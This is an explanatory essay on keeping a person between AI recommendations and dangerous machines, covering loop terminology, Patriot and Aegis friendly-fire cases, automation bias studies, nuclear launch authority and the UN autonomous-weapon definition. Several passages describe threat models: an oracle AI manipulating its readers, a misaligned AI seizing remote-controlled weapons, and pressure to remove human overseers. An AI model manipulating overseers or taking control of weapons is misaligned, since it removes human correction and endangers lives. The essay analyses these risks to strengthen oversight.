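# Keeping AI Decisions Apart from Powerful Machines and Weapons, and Defining What Counts as Powerful

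## What separating AI from powerful machines means

Separating AI from powerful machines is a proposal for limiting the physical harm AI can do. An AI system may advise on the use of a dangerous machine or weapon, but its output cannot move the machine until a person authorises it. Versions of the idea appear in arms-control diplomacy, military contracts and engineering standards. They differ mostly over which machines are dangerous enough to require a person's authorisation.

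A dam shows how the arrangement works. Suppose the operator of a reservoir runs a model that reads rain gauges and river levels and forecasts how fast the water will rise. One night the model recommends opening two gates by a metre before dawn. The recommendation appears on a screen in the control room, but no cable or network connects the model to the gates. The operator on duty compares the forecast with the gauges, telephones the campsite downstream, and then either presses the button that opens the gates or leaves them shut. Engineers call this kind of software decision support because it recommends actions that a person then orders. The motors that lift the gates are actuators, devices that turn a signal into a physical effect. Valves, triggers and steering columns are also actuators.

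*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides any working control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. At the dam, the model does the sensing and most of the decision-making. Separation puts a person between decision-making and intervention and leaves the rest of the loop to the software.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three stock phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action, so the gates stay shut until the operator presses the button. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The gates begin to rise when the forecast crosses some level, and the operator has a stop button. With a human out of the loop, the gates move and nobody can approve or stop that particular opening, perhaps because the dam has no staff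 at night.

Only a human in the loop gives separation in the sense used here. If that operator falls asleep, the dam's gates stay shut, whereas with a human on the loop they open as they would if no one were there. Separation guards against wrong actions much better than against wrong inaction, since water can overtop a dam whose gates stay shut in a flood.

One machine can also combine several positions. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes four functions of a weapon: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, and sometimes navigates by itself, but does not choose its target. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, finds targets with motion detectors, but its trigger is not autonomous. Describing either weapon as "human in the loop" is therefore inadequate without saying which functions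 a human controls.

A person cannot approve every movement of every motor. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene on a legged robot. The person in charge does not decide where each foot lands, and is content to leave that to the machine as long as it does not conflict with a higher-level command. Separation therefore always applies to actions at some level of detail, such as a particular gate opening, strike or journey.

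### Oracles and tools

An earlier version of this idea comes from the theory of very capable AI. An "oracle" AI, a name that LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle and found that even this limited design raises considerable difficulties. One is that an oracle that can't act directly can still influence the people who read its answers.

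In the same year, Holden Karnofsky proposed "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the Singularity Institute was a non-profit working on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver may take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely effects of A and the alternatives to it.

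Karnofsky thought this was very different from an oracle, which he understood as an AI with its own goals that people had shut in a box. In his view, a tool has no goals and so has no reason to deceive. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute disagreed, and his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* classifies the tool as a kind of oracle that makes plans and does not modify itself. The dispute matters less for separation than it did for them, because the dam's model has no connection to the gates whether or not it has goals.

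The term "Tool AI" has recently come back into use. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) urges governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and to encourage controllable "Tool AI" instead. Because this proposal is based on the properties of the AI, it could permit software that is autonomous but narrow, such as a program that only runs floodgates. That program is a central case for separation, which is based on the machine the AI controls.

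### The case for a person in between

The simplest argument for separation is that it keeps errors correctable. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on robots and other autonomous machines, identifies a critical failure in which the system acts confidently on a corrupted or incomplete picture of the world. For example, if a river gauge sticks, a dam's model may recommend an unnecessary release of water. The mistake does no harm while the recommendation is only text on a screen, but once the water has been released, no one can put it back.

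In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, an officer of the Soviet air defence forces, received warnings of an incoming nuclear attack and correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* notes that Petrov had 30 minutes, whereas present automated systems decide in milliseconds. His example supports separation where there is time to think, but it is poor evidence about machines that must respond faster than a person can read.

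Keeping a person between an AI and a powerful machine also means that law and custom can hold someone responsible. If the dam's operator floods the campsite, investigators know whom to question first. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of weapon, have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The philosopher Patrick Lin was more cautious, telling Conn that without human control, it could be unclear who is responsible.

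The argument for separation that most interests AI risk researchers concerns misalignment, where a system's learned objectives differ from those its designers intended. Such a system does less damage if it has no direct means of causing harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats catastrophe as a chain of steps, from a hazardous process to real-world effects and then to effects too widespread to stop. Blocking an essential step lowers the risk along that chain, and separation blocks an early one. Much of the appeal of separation is that it doesn't require solving the problem of how to give an AI the right goals.

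Sienicki and Sienicki add that alternative routes to controlling a machine need examination, and some are easy to find. The newsletter post *If you are worried about dangerous AI you should be in favour…* argues that an AI good at breaking into computers could seize remote-controlled weapons as readily as autonomous ones. If that is right, having a human operate a weapon remotely offers little protection against that kind of AI. EFF, an American digital-rights group, wants algorithms to have no final say over nuclear strikes. It also wants safeguards against generative AI that impersonates the people who give the orders. Effective separation therefore requires machines that obey their operators' real commands and reject imitations.

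### When approval means little

All of these arguments assume that the person really decides, but people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. A United States delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, observed that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgment, if any. Under guidance from the University of York, anyone who is to override a system must understand the system's limits, the consequences of the action and the surroundings in which it will happen, and should have that knowledge from some source other than the system. If the dam operator can see the river only through the model's own screen, the operator can't check the recommendation independently, and requiring a button press adds little besides delay.

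Competition also pushes firms to remove human overseers. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a person accounts for a fraction f of the time each decision takes, improving the machine can't make the whole process more than 1/f times faster. In the essay's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so even an infinitely fast algorithm could only double the speed. A trading firm would find that limit crippling and would remove the overseer. But at a dam, where a flood builds over hours, ten minutes of checking does almost no harm.

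The essay's other evidence comes from "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of the human partner's mistakes, some of them slips of the mouse. This shows that a human check can do more harm than good, though chess favours the machine because the program has complete information about the board, while the dam's model has no information about the tents.

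Some designers conclude that the check should not depend on a person approving each act. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* recommends that a learned model propose each movement and a separate authority permit it. Before the movement starts, that authority should have independent evidence that the system's picture of the world is valid, the action is feasible and a fallback is available. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) also separates proposing, deciding and executing, but has people write the rules in advance and reserves irreversible acts for them. It argues that AI governed this way can do more than AI limited to giving advice. Both designs could catch a stuck gauge. However, where software grants the permission, neither design separates AI from the machine, because the machine moves without a person authorising that movement.

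### Which actuators matter

The deeper difficulty is defining "powerful", because a workable rule has to specify which actuators matter. All useful output eventually reaches some actuator, since advice that changed nothing in the physical world would have no value. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes this point with Karnofsky's own example of driving directions. People ask for directions in order to drive, and when enough of them follow the same software, they become its appendages and affect traffic in ways no single driver chose. Karnofsky could rightly reply that each driver remains free to stop following the directions. But a rule against influencing any actuator would forbid AI altogether, and requiring a person's approval for every actuator would cover even thermostats and dishwashers.

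Legal drafting offers a starting point. Schuett (2019), in *A Legal Definition of AI*, advises lawmakers to avoid the term "artificial intelligence" altogether. They should decide which risk they want to address, find the property of the system that causes it, and define that property precisely. A good definition is neither over-inclusive, catching harmless cases, nor under-inclusive, missing dangerous ones, and a court should be able to apply it with little effort. Two of the definitions Schuett offers bear directly on separation:

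- "Physical interaction" is the ability to use sensors to perceive the physical environment, and effectors (in effect, actuators) to manipulate it.
- "Automated decision-making", which Schuett takes from European data-protection guidance, is the ability "to make decisions by technological means without human involvement".

A robot vacuum cleaner fully meets the definition of physical interaction, because its sensors detect walls and table legs, and its wheels and brush move the machine and the dirt. If that definition alone settled where separation applied, the owner would have to authorise the robot's movements. Schuett recognises this problem, and notes that an industrial robot and a vending machine both interact physically with their surroundings although their risks are very different.

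His remedy is to combine two to four elements in one rule. One of his examples covers systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) that can physically interact with their environment and also make automated decisions. The automated-decision requirement excludes the dam's gates, because a person makes the decision there, but the rule still covers a vacuum cleaner trained this way, because it sets its own path. Together, the two definitions establish that something moves without a person's approval, but they don't measure how much damage the movement could do.

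Definitions based on physical interaction can also miss danger. Schuett reasons that only systems capable of physical interaction can physically harm people or property. The dam's model has no effectors, so it falls outside the definition. But if a tired operator accepts a bad recommendation from it, the campsite will still flood.

A rule for separation therefore needs a further criterion, the property by which it sorts powerful equipment from ordinary equipment. The candidates include:

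- Named weapon class: the rule lists the kinds of weapon it covers, such as nuclear weapons.
- Function: the rule covers any system that performs a certain task, such as selecting and engaging targets.
- Location of the model: the rule depends on whether the model runs in a distant data centre or on the drone, vehicle or weapon itself, which engineers call edge deployment.
- Energy or force: the rule covers machines that can strike or press harder than a set limit.
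- Design purpose: the rule covers equipment that its makers intended to injure or destroy.
- Safety record: the rule lets a machine act alone once its accident figures are good enough.
- Consequence: the rule depends on how bad the result of a failure would be.
- Reach: the rule counts everything the system can set in motion, including through other machines and other people.

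## Human launch authority over nuclear weapons and Patriot missiles

Named weapon class is the easiest of these criteria to apply, and no one would leave nuclear weapons off the list. They are therefore a test of the other half of separation, which is keeping a person between the AI's decision and the weapon. The Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, is a harder test because it destroyed two allied aircraft in 2003 while its crews were at their consoles.

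### What governments have promised

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). China's official summary of the meeting included a similar statement, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

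Congress put a similar principle into section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's statement of American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from commanders, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. A positive action is one that somebody has to perform, such as turning a key. A commander who fails to object has not performed one, so the principle requires a human in the loop. However, "should not" is policy language, and the statement includes no test for deciding when AI has compromised a safeguard.

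The subject came up again two years later, when Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result to CNBC on 20 November. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported it as an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent at greater length, including his statement that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". "SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

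Voice of America reported in November 2026 that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

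Bessent's version covers far more weapons than the 2024 sentence but is otherwise looser. Nobody has defined a "major" military action, and an officer who glances at a recommendation before it takes effect is "involved" in the decision, though perhaps not in control of it.

### From warning to order

A decision to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack comes at the end of a sequence, which in the United States runs roughly as follows.

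1. Early warning: satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later as they rise above the horizon. AI could help to tell a launch from a fire or a reflection.
2. Assessment: officers at a warning centre compare the sensors and judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it will land. AI could merge the data and attach a probability.
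3. Advice: commanders brief the President and set out the possible responses. AI could draft the options, rank them or predict the enemy's next move.
4. Order: the President chooses and proves their identity with a code, the Pentagon sends an encrypted message, and the crews check it and launch.

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the American and Russian heartlands, and a submarine-launched missile can arrive much sooner. The first three steps use up part of that time.

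An AI system could therefore shape almost everything the President knows without touching the launch order. A president whose screen shows two hundred incoming missiles has full power not to launch, but may have no reason to hold back except doubts about the screen. This would still keep the promise of human control over "the decision". Section 1638 leaves this open, at least as its supporters read it. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, writes that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorisation (Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*).

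A good argument for allowing AI to process sensor data is that faster and more accurate processing could reduce false alarms and give the President more minutes to think. Whether it would do so depends on what happens when the software is wrong, and the best-known evidence on this comes from an incident one night in 1983.

### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly disbelieved a warning of nuclear attack, had no power to launch anything. He worked at the first two steps, where his job was to watch the output of a satellite system called Oko and report any attack to his superiors, who would pass the report on to the country's leaders.

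Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite early-warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more launches and rated its confidence as high. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation.

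Petrov doubted the alarm because it showed only five missiles. He expected an American surprise attack to involve hundreds, since anything less would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. He also distrusted Oko, which was new. He asked the operators of the ground radars, which work on a different principle from heat-sensing satellites, and they had seen nothing. He then reported a malfunction, although he later put the odds that the alarm was false at about even. Investigators eventually traced it to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

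Petrov had a few minutes, a second kind of sensor, and an idea of what a real attack would look like that was independent of the Oko warning system. He was also willing to contradict it. His good judgment that night can't show how often other officers would do the same, and he believed that a different officer on that shift would have reported the alarm to his superiors as real.

The Petrov episode shows that human judgment was useful in assessing the warning, before any decision to launch. If the Soviet Union had replaced Petrov with software, its leaders would still have had complete control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they would have received a false report of an attack, with very little time to find out that it was false.

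### How a Patriot battery fires

The Patriot goes through the same sequence in seconds. A radar scans the sky, and a computer classifies each object, or "track", as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or another type, based on its flight path and other characteristics. Two operators in a van see the result as symbols on a screen.

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, so there is a human in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so the human is on the loop. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States built in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thinks near-total automation suited Safeguard's task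 because little else would be flying at that altitude and a nuclear war would already have begun. The Patriot, however, has to work in the lower air, which is full of friendly aircraft.

The Army originally advised against using the Patriot's automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each interception. The Army came out of the war with great confidence in the system, and later staffed it with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

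### The Tornado

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The RAF's board of inquiry found that a Patriot battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004).

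The computer misclassified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the board thought they should have covered only the ones Iraq was known to have.

The crew did send the aircraft an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, to which a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. The Tornado did not reply, and the board concluded that its equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, of which the airmen had no warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring unit and had no wider picture of the airspace. The board listed this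 "autonomous" operation among the causes, using the word to mean that the battery was cut off from other units, not that it fired automatically.

A person seems to have approved this shot. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, and *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, says the decision was made by a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators for US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures.

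The sources disagree about how long the lieutenant had:

- The RAF's board put it at about one minute.
- Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds.
- The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, from an Australian Army website, counts three minutes from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft, which includes the missile's flight.

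The board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure of one minute is probably the best estimate. It also found that if the crew had waited a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would have been the most effective check available.

### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any further launch, which in theory would put a human back in the loop. According to Hawley, they let batteries stay in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned the launchers to ready.

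On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier from central Iraq and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of the cause, and they are hard to reconcile.

The official account comes from a Central Command summary, which the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported. The crew of one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later, the crew of a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided that their battery was the target. Each report made the people at all three posts "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile. The command centre then ordered the launch of two Patriot missiles.

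In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track with no real object behind it. The officer directing the battle gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Near the end of its flight the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

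Hawley had access to people and documents from the inquiries, while the public summary did not explain how the operators mistook an aeroplane for a much faster missile. That favours his version, though not decisively. A human check failed in both versions. In the official one, three groups of people checked one another without independent evidence, while in Hawley's the officer authorised the launch without realising it.

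### Why the crews believed the screen

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in the war and found that it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles did any damage. But the Patriot also shot down two allied aircraft, so 18% of its 11 engagements hit its own side.

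The board identified three shortfalls. The IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Data did not flow between the air defence systems, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating method was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That method would suit a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

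Even if the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 sorties would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missiles on the screen would have been friendly aircraft. A crew who knew only that the system was right about aircraft 99.99% of the time would not know how often to doubt its missile warnings.

The RAF board wrote that the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills crews needed to track aircraft. The general who commanded the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how anyone could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes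 of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

For about two decades before Hawley's 2017 study, such weapons had to be under "positive human control", a requirement similar to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Hawley found that no one had ever clearly defined the term, and that developers and users considered the requirement met if there was a "warm body" at the console.

### Experiments on automation bias

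How far people defer to a machine is easier to measure in medicine than in war, where so much else goes wrong at the same time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

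When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones graded 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 45%. Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more often than right, although they could examine the X-ray themselves and did not have to decide with a missile approaching.

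Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on average, while the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The training did not remove the effect of the errors, but the trial can't show how much it helped because there was no untrained group.

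Neither experiment involved weapons, and a doctor in a trial knows that no patient will suffer. But the errors in both were frequent, which should have made them easier to catch. Someone overseeing an AI system that is wrong once in ten thousand cases gets almost no practice in catching its errors. Hawley similarly argues that long periods of successful operation in air defence lead to complacency. As AI improves, overseers may therefore become worse at catching its errors, although they will need to do so less often.

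### Can training and design restore judgment?

A defender of separation can reply that all this describes neglect, and that operators would exercise real judgment if they had proper training, more time and a screen showing why the computer reached its conclusion. The Defense Science Board took this view and recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The RAF board's finding about the Tornado also supports the reply, since a crew trained to look for false alarms might well have waited.

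The Army tried some of this in 2006, when it tested new Patriot software together with a larger command post meant to give decision-makers a better picture of the airspace. Hawley, whose team took part, reported that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. But the test revealed little about what well-trained crews could have done. Hawley's team had already warned that training for it was going badly, and the crews completed the scheduled events without reaching the required standard.

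By 2017 the Army had accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong and was teaching trainees how to question its classifications. But according to Hawley, it had not substantially lengthened the training and still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 recurred whenever a test departed from its script.

The Navy has had similar experience for longer. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air flight 655. The ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed, but the crew misread what it displayed, so relying more on the system might have saved the passengers. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, the Navy then ran a seven-year research project and redesigned the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error.

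In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and pointed to rushed training, failed equipment and a captain with "low situational awareness". A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group gave the first clear warning from outside the ship, after noticing on a screen that a supposed cruise missile carried the blue marking of a friendly aircraft, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The people who were firing did not have that information.

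None of this proves that good training and design would fail. Hawley himself names air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as places where people stay reliable in dangerous and unpredictable work. But the record suggests that armed forces seldom keep up the necessary effort, even after a disaster has shown the danger of letting it lapse, and a rule that merely requires a human operator gives them no reason to do so.

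For some weapons, training cannot give operators more time to decide. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own approval for each engagement, which was a strict form of separation. Hawley judged that this took the Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for approval. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

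### What the person needs

How much time an operator needs depends on the check they have to make. A minute would have been enough to save the Tornado, because the useful check was to wait and look again. The crew of an Iranian air defence unit had about ten seconds on 8 January 2020, when they mistook Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 for a cruise missile and killed all 176 people on board. Where a machine can't leave its operator enough time, it is more honest to describe the operator as on the loop and to limit the machine in some other way, such as the safe corridors for returning aircraft that the Defense Science Board suggested.

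The University of York's guidance calls for independent information, which matters because two systems can share the same error. Suppose that each of two batteries mistakes an aircraft for a missile once in a hundred times. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in ten thousand times. If the errors have a common cause, such as the same software or the same interference, both may be wrong once in a hundred times, and the second battery makes the operators more confident but no more accurate. In the official account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the operators treated shared errors as independent ones. Petrov's ground radars were a useful check because sunlight on clouds could not cause them to give a false warning.

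The person also needs authority to refuse, which depends on what happens to those who use it. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight, but Central Command later decided against any punishment. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. An operator whose training rewards speed and who has never practised refusing has little real power to refuse.

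A request for authorisation that gets no reply has to count as refused too. An Iranian commander said that the operator who fired on flight 752 had asked for authorisation but couldn't get through. Under separation, an operator in that position holds fire. If the target had really been a missile, people could have died as a result, and anyone who proposes separation for air defence has to accept that risk.

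In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the order "Bring your launchers to ready" sounded like a preparatory step but triggered a launch. Human launch authority therefore also requires that the person know which of their actions releases the weapon.

By these standards, a president has strong authority over nuclear weapons but little time to decide whether to use them. Of the conditions for control, AI most threatens independent information, because the 2024 statement does not address warning and assessment, and section 1638, on Encode's reading, allows AI in early warning. A government that uses AI there could keep the president's information independent by maintaining a second channel, with its own sensors and analysts, that the AI does not process.

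## The United Nations definition of a lethal autonomous weapon

Diplomats in Geneva have defined autonomous weapons by function. Their definition covers any weapon that can perform certain tasks without a person, whatever it looks like. They did this because much the same software can aim a ship's gun, a missile battery or a drone, which makes a list of named weapons a poor definition. Such a list is adequate for nuclear warheads, since hardly anyone disputes what counts as one.

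The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to agree on elements of an "instrument" on these weapons, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the work had taken 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

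### What paragraph 25 covers

The definition is in paragraph 25 of the report. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the adopted wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A lethal autonomous weapon system has four features:

- It is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", so at least one part must be a weapon.
- The combination is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", which roughly means finding something, choosing it and attacking it.
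- It can do this "in a way that results in loss of life".
- It needs no "intervention by a human being operating the system".

Three sub-paragraphs adjust the definition. Under sub-paragraph A, a system stays inside the definition if people narrow its targets in advance only to a category, such as tanks. It falls outside if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack pick the specific target or group of targets. Under sub-paragraph B, a system stays inside even if someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects. Sub-paragraph C lets states change the definition later, which is why they call it a "working characterisation".

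The resulting definition nearly describes a weapon without separation. If a person must choose each specific target before the weapon can strike, that person is in the loop and sub-paragraph A exempts the weapon. If the machine chooses targets within a category, any person present is at most on the loop.

The definition does not prohibit any weapon by itself, as Pakistan pointed out at the group's final session (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Other paragraphs prohibit some of these weapons, such as inherently indiscriminate ones, and require "control and human judgement" over the rest. Türkiye told the United Nations meeting on 4 September that it does not read those words as requiring constant, direct human control. A state can therefore accept the whole text and still deploy a weapon that chooses its own targets.

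### From "integrated" to "operating together"

The group changed its description of how a weapon's parts must fit together several times. A November 2024 draft referred to an "integrated combination". By December 2025, the group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. In June 2026 the chair moved "functionally integrated" so that it described only the components. On 31 August he replaced it with "operate together".

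Governments cared about the wording because a weapon's parts may be far apart. Russia told the United Nations session that the definition had to cover systems whose targeting and command units are separate from the unit that attacks. Mexico wanted to keep "functionally integrated" for much the same reason. Israel feared that the phrase would cover outside sources of information, and proposed "integral technological components" instead. The United States wanted the text to specify that the system as a whole, rather than any single component, identifies the target. India worried about civilian research, since most of the components have more peaceful uses than military uses.

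In den Bosch thought the delegations agreed on the purpose and disagreed only on terminology. When he introduced the phrase "operate together", he told the United Nations session that it "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids terms that delegations understand differently.

Sari doubts this. He argues that "functionally integrated" suggested that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not part of the weapon. "Operating together" has no such limit. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it, and a third machine may fire. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to know in advance which machines make up the weapon.

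He adds that the word "capable" widens the definition further, because a sensor or piece of software might qualify just by being able to contribute to an attack. Equipment that nobody regards as a weapon might then need the legal review that Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

The wording partly resolves this last point by attributing the capability to the combination, so a radar alone is not an autonomous weapon. Australia also told the group that it did not read the text as intended to cover decision-support systems that supply information to such a weapon. But Sari is right that the new phrase provides no test for whether the radar belongs to the combination, and the chair's assurance doesn't provide one either. The looser phrase also helps with separation, because a manufacturer can't escape the definition by putting the computer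 that chooses targets in a different box from the gun.

### Identifying and selecting

Each task in the definition makes it narrower, because a weapon has to perform all of them to count. Norway told the United Nations session that identification had once been an alternative to the other tasks, and that making it compulsory had been "a big concession". "Identification" is also ambiguous. It could mean detecting anything that fits a profile, or recognising what the thing is. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, reports a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that one reading would exclude many systems. The stricter reading plainly would exclude them, since a weapon that fires at anything warm does not recognise what its target is.

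South Africa proposed the stronger wording "positively identify", hoping to make such weapons more reliable. Norway replied that this would exclude systems that cannot identify targets reliably, which are the most worrying ones. Norway had the better argument, because rules that require weapons to be reliable need a definition that also covers unreliable ones.

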